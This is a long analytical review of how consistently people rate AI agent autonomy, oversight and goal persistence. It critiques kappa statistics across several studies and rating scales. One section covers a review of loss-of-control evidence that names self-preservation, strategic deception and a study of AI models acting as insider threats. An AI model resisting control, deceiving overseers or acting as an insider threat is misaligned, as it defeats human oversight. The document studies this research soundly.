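So the low kappa does not show that raters found actions harder to score than orchestration, but it does point to a real weakness. Only three applications received any score below high for actions, and the raters disagreed about all three. When one rater scored an application below high, another did so only 40% of the time. If the highest level triggered a legal duty, the developers of those three applications could not have predicted whether it would apply to them.

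Observability has low raw agreement and also ranks last on AC1, so the authors' explanation of why it was difficult seems more secure. Even so, every disagreement on observability was by a single level. The spreadsheet also contains Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scales, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0.77 for observability and 0.87 for environment. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), where three raters scored a student policy chatbot from 0 to 2, Fleiss' kappa was likewise lower than alpha because it gives no credit for near misses.

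The overall kappa of 0.64 is probably too high. It is based on an expected agreement of 40%, calculated by pooling all 50 items, one for each attribute of each application. But scores for actions are mostly high and scores for observability are mostly low or middle, so raters would often match just by knowing which attribute they were scoring. Calculating expected agreement separately for each attribute and averaging the results raises it to 52%. Raw agreement across the 50 items is 79%, so kappa falls to about 0.55, or "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

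### Reviewer 3

The three reviewers gave identical scores on 34 of the 50 items. The other 16 split two to one. Reviewer 3 differed from the other two on 12 of them, and Reviewers 1 and 2 did so on two each. Reviewers 1 and 2 therefore agreed with each other on 92% of items, but each agreed with Reviewer 3 on only 72%.

Reviewer 3 scored higher than the other two on eight of the 12 items and lower on four, so was not consistently stricter or more lenient. The direction seems to depend on the attribute, since Reviewer 3 scored higher in both disagreements on human-in-the-loop and lower in both on environment. This suggests that Reviewer 3 read particular rules differently, though there are too few cases to be sure.

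An application called GraphRAG_Ollama shows how that could happen. Reviewers 1 and 2 scored it low on human-in-the-loop, and Reviewer 3 scored it high. According to the paper, one subagent requires a human, but the subagents that do the work run without one, so each score fits part of the program. The code flags seem to cover this case, since a mixture of values should get a middle score, but no reviewer gave it one.

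The paper describes another application, Dream Team, in the same way, and all three raters scored it high. Two similar arrangements were therefore scored at opposite ends of the scale, although the written rule appears to put both in the middle. The Dream Team scores count as perfect agreement in the kappa calculation.

A calibration session might well have exposed this problem, but Cihon and colleagues don't describe holding one. With even one practice application that had mixed settings, the raters would have had to decide how to score it. If Reviewer 3 had then agreed with the other two on all 12 items, the three would have been unanimous on 46 of 50. This is an optimistic upper limit, and it assumes that agreement would carry over to applications the raters had not discussed.

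The scores also don't show that Reviewer 3 was the one who was wrong. In all 12 cases the published consensus follows Reviewers 1 and 2, but they may both have missed something in the code that Reviewer 3 found. A better check would be to run the disputed applications and see, for example, whether GraphRAG_Ollama acts without asking anyone. The authors suggest that future work compare code inspection with run-time results.

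The published consensus score also differs from the majority score twice, both times on observability. All three raters gave Dream Team a middle score, but the published score is lower. Two of the three gave an application called Sibyl System a high score, but the published score is in the middle. The raters may have changed their minds in discussion, or someone may have made a copying error.

### What a cut-off would have done

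Cihon and colleagues did not add up the scores or propose a cut-off. Suppose, however, that a law counted each attribute as 0, 1 or 2 and imposed a duty from a total of 7 out of 10. The three raters would have disagreed about whether the duty applied to half of the applications:

| Application | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream Team | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| GraphRAG_Ollama | 2 | 2 | 7 |
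| AutoTx | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| h2oGPT | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-Academic | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Most of these are differences of one point. GraphRAG_Ollama is the exception, because Reviewer 3 scored it higher on four of the five attributes.

The number of disputed applications depends heavily on the cut-off. Two would be in dispute at a cut-off of 8, and only one at a cut-off of 6. The number also depends on who does the scoring. At a cut-off of 7, Reviewers 1 and 2 would have disagreed only about GPT-Academic, while Reviewer 3 would have disagreed with Reviewer 1 about five applications and with Reviewer 2 about four.

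### What ten applications cannot establish

With only ten applications, a single score can change kappa considerably. Reviewer 3 scored AutoTx high for actions, while the other two scored it middle. If Reviewer 3 had also scored it middle, raw agreement on actions would have risen from 80% to 87% and kappa from 0.30 to 0.60, the same as for environment. The ranking of attributes by kappa is therefore weak evidence of which are hardest to score.

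The raw rates are almost as uncertain. Seven unanimous results out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%, and that range assumes a random sample. These applications were instead selected for popularity or significance.

The sample also leaves parts of the scale almost untested. No application received a low consensus score for actions, and only one individual score was low, so the pilot cannot show whether raters would recognise a system that only converses. The sample includes no closed-source products and none built on a framework other than AutoGen. Cihon and colleagues think assessors with access to the code could use their approach on proprietary applications. But those programs will often lack AutoGen's settings, so assessors would need new flags and a new test of agreement.

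Three raters are too few to estimate how often an assessor will read the rules differently, as Reviewer 3 did. The pilot's results are compatible with a rate of one in three, which would be a serious problem for a regulator, or one in thirty, which occasional retraining might be enough to fix.

It also does not settle what counts as the system. AutoGen Studio and Composio are platforms on which users build applications with different degrees of autonomy. Cihon and colleagues say later work could separate platforms from applications.

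The authors also conclude that developers readily adopted AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, and they suggest that regulators could encourage safer defaults. They name Composio as an exception because it runs code outside the container that AutoGen uses by default. But seven of the ten applications scored at a higher level on environment, which is flagged when the container has been switched off. This suggests that developers overrode the container default quite often.

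### Which properties the pilot tested

In the pilot, Cihon and colleagues set out to measure "decision autonomy", a system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. They expressly set aside the broader idea of agenticness, so their five attributes cover only part of it.

Three attributes bear on directness of impact. Actions and environment show what an agent can change, and human-in-the-loop shows whether a person is involved before the change happens. Environment is only loosely related to directness, because a container may limit the damage an action does without involving a person. For the cloud-bill agent, human-in-the-loop would be the most informative of the three, but AutoGen's setting records how often an agent consults someone, not which cancellations need approval.

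Observability shows whether someone can find out what an agent did, which is useful for oversight but is not one of the three properties.

Orchestration measures how long agents may keep interacting, since its flag is a limit on rounds of conversation or automatic replies. It doesn't measure goal persistence, which is whether agents keep pursuing one goal. An agent with a limit could still resume the same goal every morning, while one without a limit could drift from one task to another.

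The authors left out how specific an agent's goals are because they think this depends on the model and its deployment, which code inspection alone may not capture. The pilot therefore did not test underspecification or goal persistence, and its result of 0.64, or 0.55 after the correction above, does not show whether assessors could agree on either.

### Later work

Cihon and colleagues planned to refine the method and then use AI-assisted grading to apply it to all open-source AutoGen applications. No one appears to have published a replication or scaled-up version of the pilot.

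The closest follow-up is *How are AI agents used?* by Stein (2026), who also co-wrote the earlier paper. Stein used a language model to classify 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents. Each tool counted as perception if it reads data, reasoning if it analyses data, or action if it changes something outside the agent. Human validators classified samples of the tools without seeing the model's answers and matched the model on 81% of direct-impact labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7.

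That is much better than the pilot's 0.30 for actions, but here a rater only had to decide whether one tool reads a file or edits it, not work out everything an application might do. The labels were also more evenly spread, with 51% of all the tools classed as perception, 13% as reasoning and 36% as action.

When validators judged whole servers, which usually bundle several tools, agreement slipped only to 78%, but kappa fell to 0.5. Most servers include at least one action tool, so the prevalence effect may explain much of the drop in kappa. Agreement was lowest, at 72% with a kappa of 0.3, on whether a server gives an agent access to a constrained or an open environment. This gives some support to the pilot's finding that environments are hard to classify consistently.

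Stein covers only what an agent's tools allow it to do. He treats autonomy as depending on how a system is configured, and goal complexity as a separate property, but measures neither. The study therefore extends one part of the pilot and does not help answer the question of oversight.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) comes closer to a judgement about autonomy, although it rated people's use of AI, not the systems. Two of its authors independently scored how much each of 20 participants had delegated, on a five-level scale. They gave the same level to only half of the participants but never differed by more than one level (weighted kappa 0.65). The study's coders agreed more often on narrower questions about how participants approached each of four phases of the work, matching on 91% of decisions (kappa 0.84).

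## Survey respondents rate autonomy and impact with and without a rubric

The three researchers in the AutoGen pilot had each application's full code, whereas members of the public in a larger, older experiment had only a few sentences about each system. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) describes this experiment, in which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tested four draft frameworks for classifying AI. Three grew out of discussions with the US Department of Homeland Security, and the fourth came from a working group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In total, 361 people made 1,831 classifications.

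CSET ran the survey in September and December 2020, before today's agents existed. The systems rated included a ship-based missile defence, a program that finds icebergs in satellite images, a credit-scoring tool and AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go. Each had one fixed job, and none took an open-ended goal and chose its own tools. The results therefore show how people apply an autonomy scale, but not how well they would rate a modern agent.

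### What respondents rated

Frameworks A, B and C each had two ratings, autonomy and impact. Impact was high if a system's decisions could lead to death, a grave risk to national security, a violation of civil rights or major disruption of an organisation's core work. It was medium if the decisions could cause financial harm or disruption that people could contain, and low if they had little or no effect.

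This dimension is about the severity of consequences, despite its name. CSET's autonomy dimension is closer to directness of impact, because it depends on whether a human comes between a system's output and its effect on the world.

| What the system does in normal operation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides and acts without a human | High | Significant | Action |
| Makes a prediction or recommendation, and a human acts on it | Medium | Some | Decision |
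| Flags information, and a human evaluates it, decides and acts | Low | Minimal | Perception |
| Needs a human in every process | None | (no such level) | (no such level) |

Framework C's autonomy levels don't perfectly match directness. A cloud-bill agent that recommends cancellations would have decision autonomy, and one that only flags unusual charges would have perception autonomy, but both are equally indirect because an employee makes every change. An agent that makes small changes itself and waits for approval of large ones doesn't fit an obvious level, because it has action autonomy for some changes and decision autonomy for others.

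Framework D, an early version of the OECD's framework, covered nine dimensions, including industrial sector, type of user, data structure, impact and autonomy.

CSET recruited respondents in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and assigned each person one framework. Each respondent rated three to five systems. The survey took just under 11 minutes on average, and respondents had no calibration session.

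### What counted as agreement

Aiken calls a rating consistent if at least 65% of respondents gave a system the same level on a dimension, and accurate if at least 65% gave the level that experts had chosen.

A 65% threshold is fairly low. If exactly 65% of respondents choose one of three levels and the rest split evenly between the other two, a random pair of respondents will agree only 48% of the time (0.65² + 0.175² + 0.175²). Aiken chose 65% so that, after allowing for sampling error, she could be confident that more than half of people would give the same answer. That is reasonable for comparing questionnaires, but a company would want more than an even chance that a second assessor would reach the same result.

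The results also depend heavily on the threshold for counting ratings as consistent. When Aiken lowered it to anything over 50%, the number of systems with consistent autonomy ratings more than doubled under Frameworks B and C.

An appendix reports how often pairs of respondents gave the same rating under Frameworks A, B and C, without correcting for chance. Agreement ranges from 94%, for the impact of the missile defence under B and C, to 28%, for the autonomy of two systems under Framework A. Choosing evenly at random among Framework A's four levels would produce 25% agreement. One of the two systems scans video from an aircraft and flags people in the water, and the crew decides whether to respond. That is very close to Framework A's definition of low autonomy, but respondents' ratings were still spread across the levels.

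Aiken treats accuracy as the weaker measure because the experts who classified the systems did not always agree. Usually three to five experts classified each system, though sometimes only one did, and CSET combined their answers into a single classification.

Respondents may have rated one system, Caster, better than the experts did. Caster predicts harmful interactions between drugs, and scientists then evaluate its predictions. Under Framework D, 76% of respondents gave it medium autonomy, while the experts chose low. Framework D defines medium autonomy as providing predictions or recommendations for human action, so the majority's rating seems at least as faithful to the text as the experts'.

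### Keeping a summary in view

The experiment used Framework A to test what CSET calls a rubric, a grid that described each combination of autonomy level and impact level in a sentence or two. About half of the respondents saw the grid beside every system they rated, along with a line encouraging them to use it.

The survey questionnaire, CSET's *Classifying AI Systems*, shows that all Framework A respondents first read full definitions of every level, so both groups had a rubric in the usual sense of a written scale. The experiment tested whether keeping a summary of the scale in view while rating helps.

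The grid helped respondents match the experts' ratings. Respondents without it matched the experts on 43% of their ratings, compared with an average of 51% across all the frameworks. The difference between the two Framework A groups was statistically significant at the 95% level in a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in only one direction.

Aiken based that test on 970 ratings without the grid and 850 with it, which came from 97 and 85 people giving ten ratings each. Someone who misunderstood a definition probably misapplied it several times, so a test that treats every rating as independent overstates the certainty of the effect, though the effect is still plausible.

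The grid's benefit is also less clear for autonomy than for impact. Of the eight systems that appeared only in Framework A, three had accurate and consistent impact ratings without the grid, and five did with it. None had an accurate and consistent autonomy rating in either group. The grid may have brought autonomy ratings closer together without getting any of these systems to 65%.

*Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken and Dunn's interactive guide to the study, reports that Frameworks C and D produced accurate and consistent ratings at more than twice the rate of Framework A without the grid. Very little of that improvement can be credited to the grid, because Frameworks C and D differed from Framework A in several other ways.

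### Did descriptive labels help?

Comparing frameworks B and C nearly isolates the effect of the labels. Both define the autonomy levels in identical words and show respondents the same grid and the same three example systems, classified in the same way. The levels are labeled "significant", "some" and "minimal" in B, and "action", "decision" and "perception" in C.

Aiken lists better autonomy ratings under the descriptive labels among the study's main findings. But she contrasts those labels with "high", "medium" and "low", which are the labels in Frameworks A and D, not B. The comparison between B and C gives the claim little support:

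- Under C, two of eight systems had accurate and consistent autonomy ratings. Under B, at least one did and at most two.
- Individual respondents using C matched the experts on 48% of autonomy ratings, and Aiken describes the rates under B as similar.
- C did better overall, with accurate and consistent ratings on 44% of its 16 system dimensions, but Aiken attributes its lead mainly to impact.

The last result is odd because B and C have the same impact labels and definitions. It seems more likely to be a chance difference between the two groups, especially as each framework covered only eight systems, so one system moving from 64% to 65% raises a dimension's rate by 12.5 percentage points. But clearer autonomy labels might also have left respondents with more attention for the impact question.

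A shorter account of the study, OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, more cautiously reports only "some evidence" that descriptive labels helped, which seems about right. The labels could still be useful, since a term like "action autonomy" reminds a rater what to look for, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest benefit.

Autonomy ratings became more consistent between Framework A and the two later frameworks. Aiken credits the shorter definitions and the removal of the "no autonomy" level. Those explanations are reasonable, but any of several other changes could also account for some of the improvement. Frameworks B and C added the three classified examples, definitions that appeared when respondents moved the mouse over a term, and a separate option for systems that were not AI. CSET also dropped eight systems, added two, and surveyed new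 respondents three months later.

The content of the scale also changed. Framework A required a highly autonomous system to have "capability for self-governance and the ability to adapt to uncertainty" and to be able to act without a human. A missile defence that fires automatically by fixed rules meets the second condition but perhaps not the first. Frameworks B and C covered only who decides and who acts. Framework A in effect combined something like underspecification and something like directness in one score, and separating them may have helped as much as any change of labels.

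### Why impact was easier to rate

Respondents rated impact more consistently than autonomy under every framework. With Framework C, five of eight systems had consistent impact ratings and two had consistent autonomy ratings. Individual respondents matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings and 48% of autonomy ratings. With Framework D, most of the seven systems had accurate and consistent impact ratings, but none had accurate and consistent autonomy ratings.

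Eleven US government staff also completed the survey, using Frameworks A, B and C. They matched the experts on 58% of ratings, slightly more than the public's 52%. Again, a larger share of impact ratings (57%) than autonomy ratings (29%) were consistent. Only four to six of the staff rated each system, so these figures are very rough.

Part of the explanation is that almost everyone can see some consequences, such as that a missile defence could lead to deaths. Respondents may also have shared a general belief that AI is important. Framework D asked whether each system performed a critical activity, and Aiken found respondents reluctant to say no. For both the credit-scoring tool and a tool that rates the quality of face images, more respondents answered yes than no, although the experts considered both tools non-critical.

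A shared leaning like this raises raw agreement. CSET did not calculate kappa or any other chance-corrected coefficient, so it is uncertain how much of impact's advantage over autonomy would remain after correcting for chance.

Autonomy ratings tended to be consistent only for systems at the highest level. This suggests that people can recognise a system that plainly acts by itself but struggle with the distinctions below that. The iceberg program, C-CORE, is a good example. It identifies objects in satellite images, determines their type, position and size, and automatically enters them in a marine safety database that officials consult. A respondent could reasonably choose any of Framework C's three levels:

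- action, because the program changes a database without asking anyone
- decision, because it determines what each object is
- perception, because it only supplies information that officials evaluate.

If a legal duty began at action autonomy, confusion between the two lower levels would not matter. Systems like C-CORE would still cause disputes, because it is unclear under the framework whether adding a record to a database counts as an action. The same question could arise for an agent that updates a customer file or drafts an invoice.

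### Thin descriptions

Aiken found that ratings varied more when a system's description did not include a specific use. The face-image tool's description only implied that the tool belonged to the scientific and technical sector, and respondents placed it in sectors ranging from information and communication to public administration.

Respondents seem to have filled such gaps with assumptions. According to the description, the tool scores image quality and developers of facial recognition use the scores, but 64% of respondents thought the tool posed a risk to fundamental rights. Aiken suggests that public debate about facial recognition may have influenced them.

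This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the grid because the systems with vague descriptions may have been harder to classify for other reasons. A better experiment than CSET's would give some respondents a thin description of a system and others a full description of the same system.

### The OECD's conflicting results

OECD (2021), an early note on Framework D, lists "action autonomy" among the better-rated dimensions. This seems to contradict Aiken's finding, drawn from the same survey, that people struggled with that dimension. The note dates from January 2021 and covers the first 38 respondents and their 114 classifications.

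The note and Aiken also set different standards. The note counts autonomy as a success because a majority of respondents gave the expert answer for five of the seven systems. Aiken required 65%.

The different standards explain only part of the conflict. In Aiken's full results, one of the seven systems had a consistent autonomy rating at the 65% threshold. Lowering the threshold to anything over 50% raised that to three, still fewer than the five in the note. The early figures averaged only about 16 classifications per system, so nine people could form a majority, and the first results were probably partly due to chance.

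According to the note, uneven dropout is also a problem when comparing Framework D with the others. Of the people who read a framework's instructions and then quit before classifying anything, 76% had Framework D. Those who stayed may have been more patient or interested than respondents to the shorter frameworks, which would make Framework D look better than it is.

In June 2021, the OECD ran a separate test, inviting people from government, business, civil society and universities to try an expanded version of the framework. The *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (OECD, 2022) analyses 151 complete surveys on seven systems. Average consistency, which appears to be the share of respondents who gave the most common answer, was 56% for autonomy and 70% for risks to human rights. Both questions had three possible answers. Autonomy tied for the second-lowest consistency among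 the criteria with reported figures, above only the appropriateness and quality of the data.

The next table shows the results by system. For these two questions, "high" means that over 65% of respondents gave the same answer, and "medium" means that over 50% did.

| System | Complete surveys | Consistency on autonomy | Consistency on human rights risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-CORE | 7 | Low | High |
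| Credit scoring | 26 | Low | High |
| Caster | 10 | Medium | High |
| AlphaGo Zero | 28 | High | High |
| Voice assistant | 17 | Medium | Medium |
| Face-image tool | 12 | Medium | Medium |
| Recommendation engine | 51 | Low | Medium |

Consistency in rating autonomy was low for credit scoring but medium for the voice assistant, a much more general system. These results fit poorly with the OECD's conclusion that respondents classify specific applications, such as credit scoring and AlphaGo Zero, more consistently than general ones.

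The OECD's own publications also differ on credit scoring. The framework document gives a credit-scoring system low autonomy, while the slides for the framework's launch that same month, OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), give such systems medium autonomy, with a "human on-the-loop". The presenters may have had a different deployment in mind, since a bank could have staff review every score or only monitor the results. If so, classifying credit scoring in general is of little use to a regulator who needs to know which bank must comply.

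### From survey respondents to trained assessors

Agreement was low in these surveys, but trained auditors might do better. CSET's respondents spent a couple of minutes on each system and could not ask questions or inspect anything. An auditor could find out whether a loan officer really reviews each credit score, and would have time to learn the scale.

It is less clear how much technical knowledge alone would help. Aiken found no significant difference in accuracy between respondents who said they were familiar with AI and those who did not. But only seven people said they were extremely familiar with it, and self-reported familiarity is quite different from training on this rubric.

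Some of the disagreement came from the frameworks, and better access would not remove it. An auditor who reads all of C-CORE's code still has to decide whether a database entry is an action. Respondents who criticised the frameworks most often said that definitions were unclear, and next most often asked for more examples. In its early note, the OECD also acknowledges some uncertainty about where a system starts and ends, which auditors would face too.

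Everyone who rated a system in the survey read the same description, so their disagreements came from how they interpreted it. Auditors would gather their own evidence, which adds another source of disagreement. They might therefore agree less than the survey respondents did.

This experiment provides better evidence for the grid than for any other design feature, because the two groups differed only in whether they received the grid and a line encouraging its use. The grid might have a smaller effect on auditors who already know the scale, but providing a one-page summary takes little effort.

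## Scales for goal persistence and underspecification

The AutoGen pilot and CSET's survey tested how people score autonomy and oversight. Neither included a score for how long a system keeps pursuing one goal, and underspecification appeared only as part of one broad definition of autonomy. A more recent scale comes closer to measuring both properties, but only one person has applied it.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores AI systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including Goal Formation and Temporal Persistence. Each dimension gets two scores, one for when the system is working on something a user started and one for when it is idle. Presgraves, an independent researcher, scored six systems: the task agents Claude Code, Manus and Hermes, the consumer assistants ChatGPT and Siri, and a companion program called Airi. Presgraves was the only rater for all 84 scores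 and also built Airi. Presgraves discloses this conflict and describes agreement between raters as unknown.

The evidence behind the scores is also uneven. Presgraves scored Airi after about eleven months of direct use, and the other five mainly from public documentation, published prompts and product behaviour as of May 2026. Airi got the highest scores, perhaps partly because Presgraves had seen much more of it.

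For each score, Presgraves quotes the test that the system met, lists the evidence and explains why the system did not reach the next level. A second rater who disagreed could therefore see exactly where the two judgments differed, which the AutoGen pilot's bare spreadsheet does not allow. The files are public, and Presgraves invites others to rescore the systems.

### What the levels leave open

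This table abridges the already short tests for the two relevant dimensions but keeps the wording most likely to affect a score.

| Level | Goal Formation | Temporal Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does only the task in the prompt | Keeps context within a single session |
| 2 | Splits an assigned goal into steps using "predefined templates" | Retrieves earlier data through "deterministic database queries" |
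| 3 | "Dynamically adapts sub-goals" to reach an assigned objective | "Synthesizes and prioritizes memories" to guide what it does now |
| 4 | Pursues long-term objectives of its own, whatever users prompt | Maintains a "continuous, evolving internal identity" across sessions |
| 5 | Defines its own purpose and overrides assigned tasks that conflict with it | Merges long-term memory into a "self-modifying identity" |

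Up to level 3, Goal Formation measures how a system finds its route to a goal, and it tracks underspecification because the system needs less instruction at each level. Level 4 depends instead on who chose the goal. The cloud-bill agent needs no instruction beyond "cut our cloud bill", which is as little as an agent with an assigned goal can need, but it cannot score above 3 while it works on that goal because the company assigned it.

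Temporal Persistence is further from goal persistence because it concerns memory and identity. An agent could remember every session and still drop its goal after the first refusal, while one that remembers only a four-word instruction between sessions could pursue it for months.

Two assessors could also read the tests differently. Presgraves intends the tests to work without access to a system's architecture or source code, but templates and database queries are internal details. Suppose the cloud-bill agent produces a six-step plan every night. One assessor might notice that the plans look alike, infer a template, and give the agent a 2 for Goal Formation. Another might notice that step four changed after a refused permission and give it a 3, and they could find out who was right only by checking the code.

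Assessors could also disagree because the scale's general description of its levels can support a different score from the Goal Formation test. The description places a system that "sets sub-goals autonomously" at level 4, but the test gives a 3 to a system that adapts its sub-goals to an assigned objective. Presgraves gave all three task agents a 3 for their work on assigned tasks. An assessor who started from the general description could defend a 4 on the same evidence.

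Scheduled work is even harder to score. Claude Code and Manus can both run on a schedule the user sets, and Presgraves gave each a 2 for idle-time Cognitive Autonomy but a 0 for idle-time Goal Formation. Hermes, which runs a nightly self-improvement cycle, got a 2 for both. The scale's general criterion for a 2 in idle time is scheduled work, so another assessor might well give all three agents a 2 for Goal Formation. This matters for goal persistence because a schedule is probably the simplest way to keep an agent on one goal for months.

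A second rater for these six systems could reveal such problems but could not measure them well. For work on assigned tasks, Presgraves gave four systems a 3 for Goal Formation and the other two a 2. If a second rater differed by one level on a single system, kappa would fall from 1 to between 0.57 and 0.70.

### Whether a timer counts as a trigger

Presgraves allows a 4 for idle time only if the system passes the paper's Idle-Gap Test. The assessor removes every trigger (user prompts, scheduled jobs and events in the environment) and watches whether the system still does anything prompted by its internal state. If it does nothing, it gets at most a 3.

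Assessors may get different answers from this test because a program that acts while idle usually has some kind of internal clock, and they must first decide whether the clock is one of the triggers to remove. Presgraves treats a clock as a rule if an observer could predict the output from it, as with a program that posts a quotation every hour. If the clock only gives the system time to run, and the system's internal state determines what it does, Presgraves calls the clock a "substrate" and leaves it on.

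For example, three assessors could read the same logs from the cloud-bill agent and give it different scores. Suppose the agent runs every hour, reads its own notes and the current bill, and decides what to look into. One assessor sees an hourly job and gives it a 2. Another argues that it responds to changes in the bill, which are events in its environment, and gives it a 3. A third argues that the schedule only starts it and that its notes determine what it does, and gives it a 4.

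Airi's scores depend on this choice. Airi combines a timer with interruptions triggered by its internal state, and Presgraves argues that the timer only allocates computing time. A rater who rejected that argument would, by Presgraves's account, cap the affected idle-time scores at 2. Airi has a 4 on six of the seven dimensions in idle time. If the cap applied to all six, its average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, close to Hermes's 1.86. If a legal duty began at an idle-time score of 3 for Goal Formation, it would apply to Airi only if the rater accepted Presgraves's argument about the timer.

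The paper's history gives a little more evidence that the rules matter. An earlier version of the scale had a single score for each dimension and did not separate active work from idle time. When Presgraves rescored the same systems from the same evidence under the new, clearer rules, several of the scores for active work changed. A calibration session aims for a similar effect among several people, but a single rater cannot show whether others would make the same changes.

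### How much human help a task needs

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) do report agreement on a question related to underspecification. They asked 52 AI researchers and practitioners how much human involvement AI agents would need for particular work tasks, such as analysing a loan applicant's financial statements. The full database covers 844 tasks from 104 occupations. At least two experts independently rated each task on a five-level scale, from H1, where the agent handles the task alone, to H5, where it cannot function without continuous human involvement.

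Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51 for these ratings and 0.54 for a companion question about how far current systems could automate the task. Both figures are below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

The study also used additional reviews to keep the standard deviation of each task's ratings at or below one level. If Shao and colleagues calculated alpha after those reviews, the alpha for fully independent experts was probably below 0.51. The limit was fairly loose, though, because two experts who differ by one level always meet it. If all the ratings together had a standard deviation of one level and alpha treated the steps between levels as equal, an alpha of 0.51 would mean that two experts typically differed by about one level on the same task.

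A one-level difference can matter a good deal. Shao and colleagues treat H1 and H2 as suited to automation and H3 to H5 as suited to systems that assist a person, so if one expert rates a task H2 and another rates it H3, their ratings would lead developers to build different kinds of system.

Some of the disagreement may come from overlapping definitions. An H2 agent needs "minimal human input for optimal performance", while an H4 agent "requires human input to successfully complete the task", and human input can be both minimal and required. Suppose the cloud-bill agent does everything itself except enter a code that only the finance director holds. One expert could choose H2 because the help takes five seconds, and another could choose H4 because the task fails without it. The survey question described the levels more simply, from "no collaboration needed" to "essential collaboration needed",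 but "essential" could still refer to either the amount of help or its importance.

The experts also rated tasks rather than particular agents. They drew on what they knew of existing systems between January and May 2025, so two of them could easily have had different products in mind. Assessors who all examined the same named agent would not have that problem and might agree more.

Human involvement only partly matches underspecification. An agent may need a person to explain how to do the job, check the result or approve an action, and only the need for explanation bears on underspecification. Neither Presgraves nor Shao and colleagues had two raters score the same agent on how much instruction it needed.

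### Three reviewers judge whether studies measure agency

Assessors might avoid some of these problems by relying on published tests of an agent's behaviour, but they would then have to agree on which tests measure the right thing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, including agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. It rates the quality of the studies, so its ratings do not show how well people would agree about the systems.

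Some studies addressed more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs. Three authors independently rated each pair on whether the study measures the property, whether it covers all of the property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They rated each criterion "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and a written rubric described each rating for each criterion.

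The three reviewers gave the same answer for 45 of the 75 ratings, or 60%. Another 29 split two to one, and on one rating all three differed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.24 and AC1 was 0.67, which is another case of the prevalence effect, since the reviewers chose "proceed with caution" 78.7% of the time.

Uuk and colleagues give that explanation for the low kappa and cite the higher AC1 as a sign of substantial agreement. However, their published ratings suggest that reviewers agreed mostly on the least decisive answer, "proceed with caution". When one reviewer chose it, another reviewer of the same item did so 84% of the time, compared with 42% for "reasonable" and 25% for "insufficient".

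Under the review's rules, a single rating of "insufficient" made a study's evidence on a property "speculative", however well the study did on the other two questions. If each of the three reviewers had applied this rule to their own ratings alone, they would have disagreed about whether the evidence was speculative for 13 of the 25 pairs.

The authors settled their differences by majority vote on each question. For two of the pairs, two of the three reviewers found a disqualifying flaw, but under different questions, so both were outvoted. The evidence for those pairs was therefore not labeled "speculative", even though most of the reviewers would have labeled it that way. A regulator that combined three assessors' scores property by property could get the same kind of result.

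The ratings for agency are the most relevant here. Uuk and colleagues define agency as the ability to act autonomously, make and carry out plans, use tools and pursue goals. They assessed three studies of it. One, by Lynch and colleagues, examined whether AI models could become insider threats. The other two, by Kwa and Cheng and by Kwa, West and colleagues, came from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The reviewers gave the following answers on whether each study measures agency.

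| Study | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch and colleagues | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution |
| Kwa and Cheng | Insufficient | Caution | Insufficient |
| Kwa, West and colleagues | Insufficient | Caution | Caution |

The reviewers split two to one on whether each of the three studies measured agency at all. They agreed about the studies' limits, unanimously choosing "proceed with caution" for all three on the other two questions. Three studies are very few, but the same tendency appears across all eight properties. The reviewers were unanimous on 13 of 25 ratings of whether a study measures the property, and on 16 of 25 for each of the other two questions.

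One likely reason is that the definition of agency covers several abilities. The length of the tasks an agent can finish is good evidence of planning and tool use, but weaker evidence that the agent pursues goals. A reviewer thinking of planning will therefore rate METR's studies more highly than one thinking of goals.

Even these figures may overstate how much the reviewers agreed. The reviewers used AI models to identify possible weaknesses in each study, and no strict rule kept the models' comments out of the scoring. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that these comments were partly shared between raters, which could have made their ratings more similar. They call the evidence for agency "weakly plausible", but found that it would be "speculative" with stricter reviewers and "highly plausible" with more lenient ones.

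### A contrast from document coding

Raters agree much more when they only have to record what a document contains. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) scored reports about AI models on how fully they describe evaluations of seven social impacts, such as bias, privacy and carbon emissions. A report gets 0 for no mention of an evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results without enough detail on method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

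Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the scoring, and pairs of them independently scored 390 items. The two scores matched exactly on 85.4% of these items and were within one point on 96.2%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the reports that developers published when they released a model, and 0.83 for later sources, mostly from third parties.

This task is easier than auditing an agent, and such an audit could share only some of its advantages. Both scorers read the same text and can often confirm a score of 0 by searching it, so they mainly have to judge how much detail is enough. A regulator could write similar questions about agents, such as whether the vendor's manual states a limit on how long the agent runs unattended, and could probably expect similar agreement.

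Such questions would raise the problem of the assessor who trusts the manual again. Reuel and colleagues scored only whether a report included an evaluation and in how much detail, not whether the evaluation was sound. Even though both scorers read the same text, their agreement on the developers' own release reports was below the 0.80 that Krippendorff normally requires.

### Whose description of the goal?

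Some disagreement about goal persistence may come from the idea of a goal itself. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively because the result depends on how the observer describes the goal.

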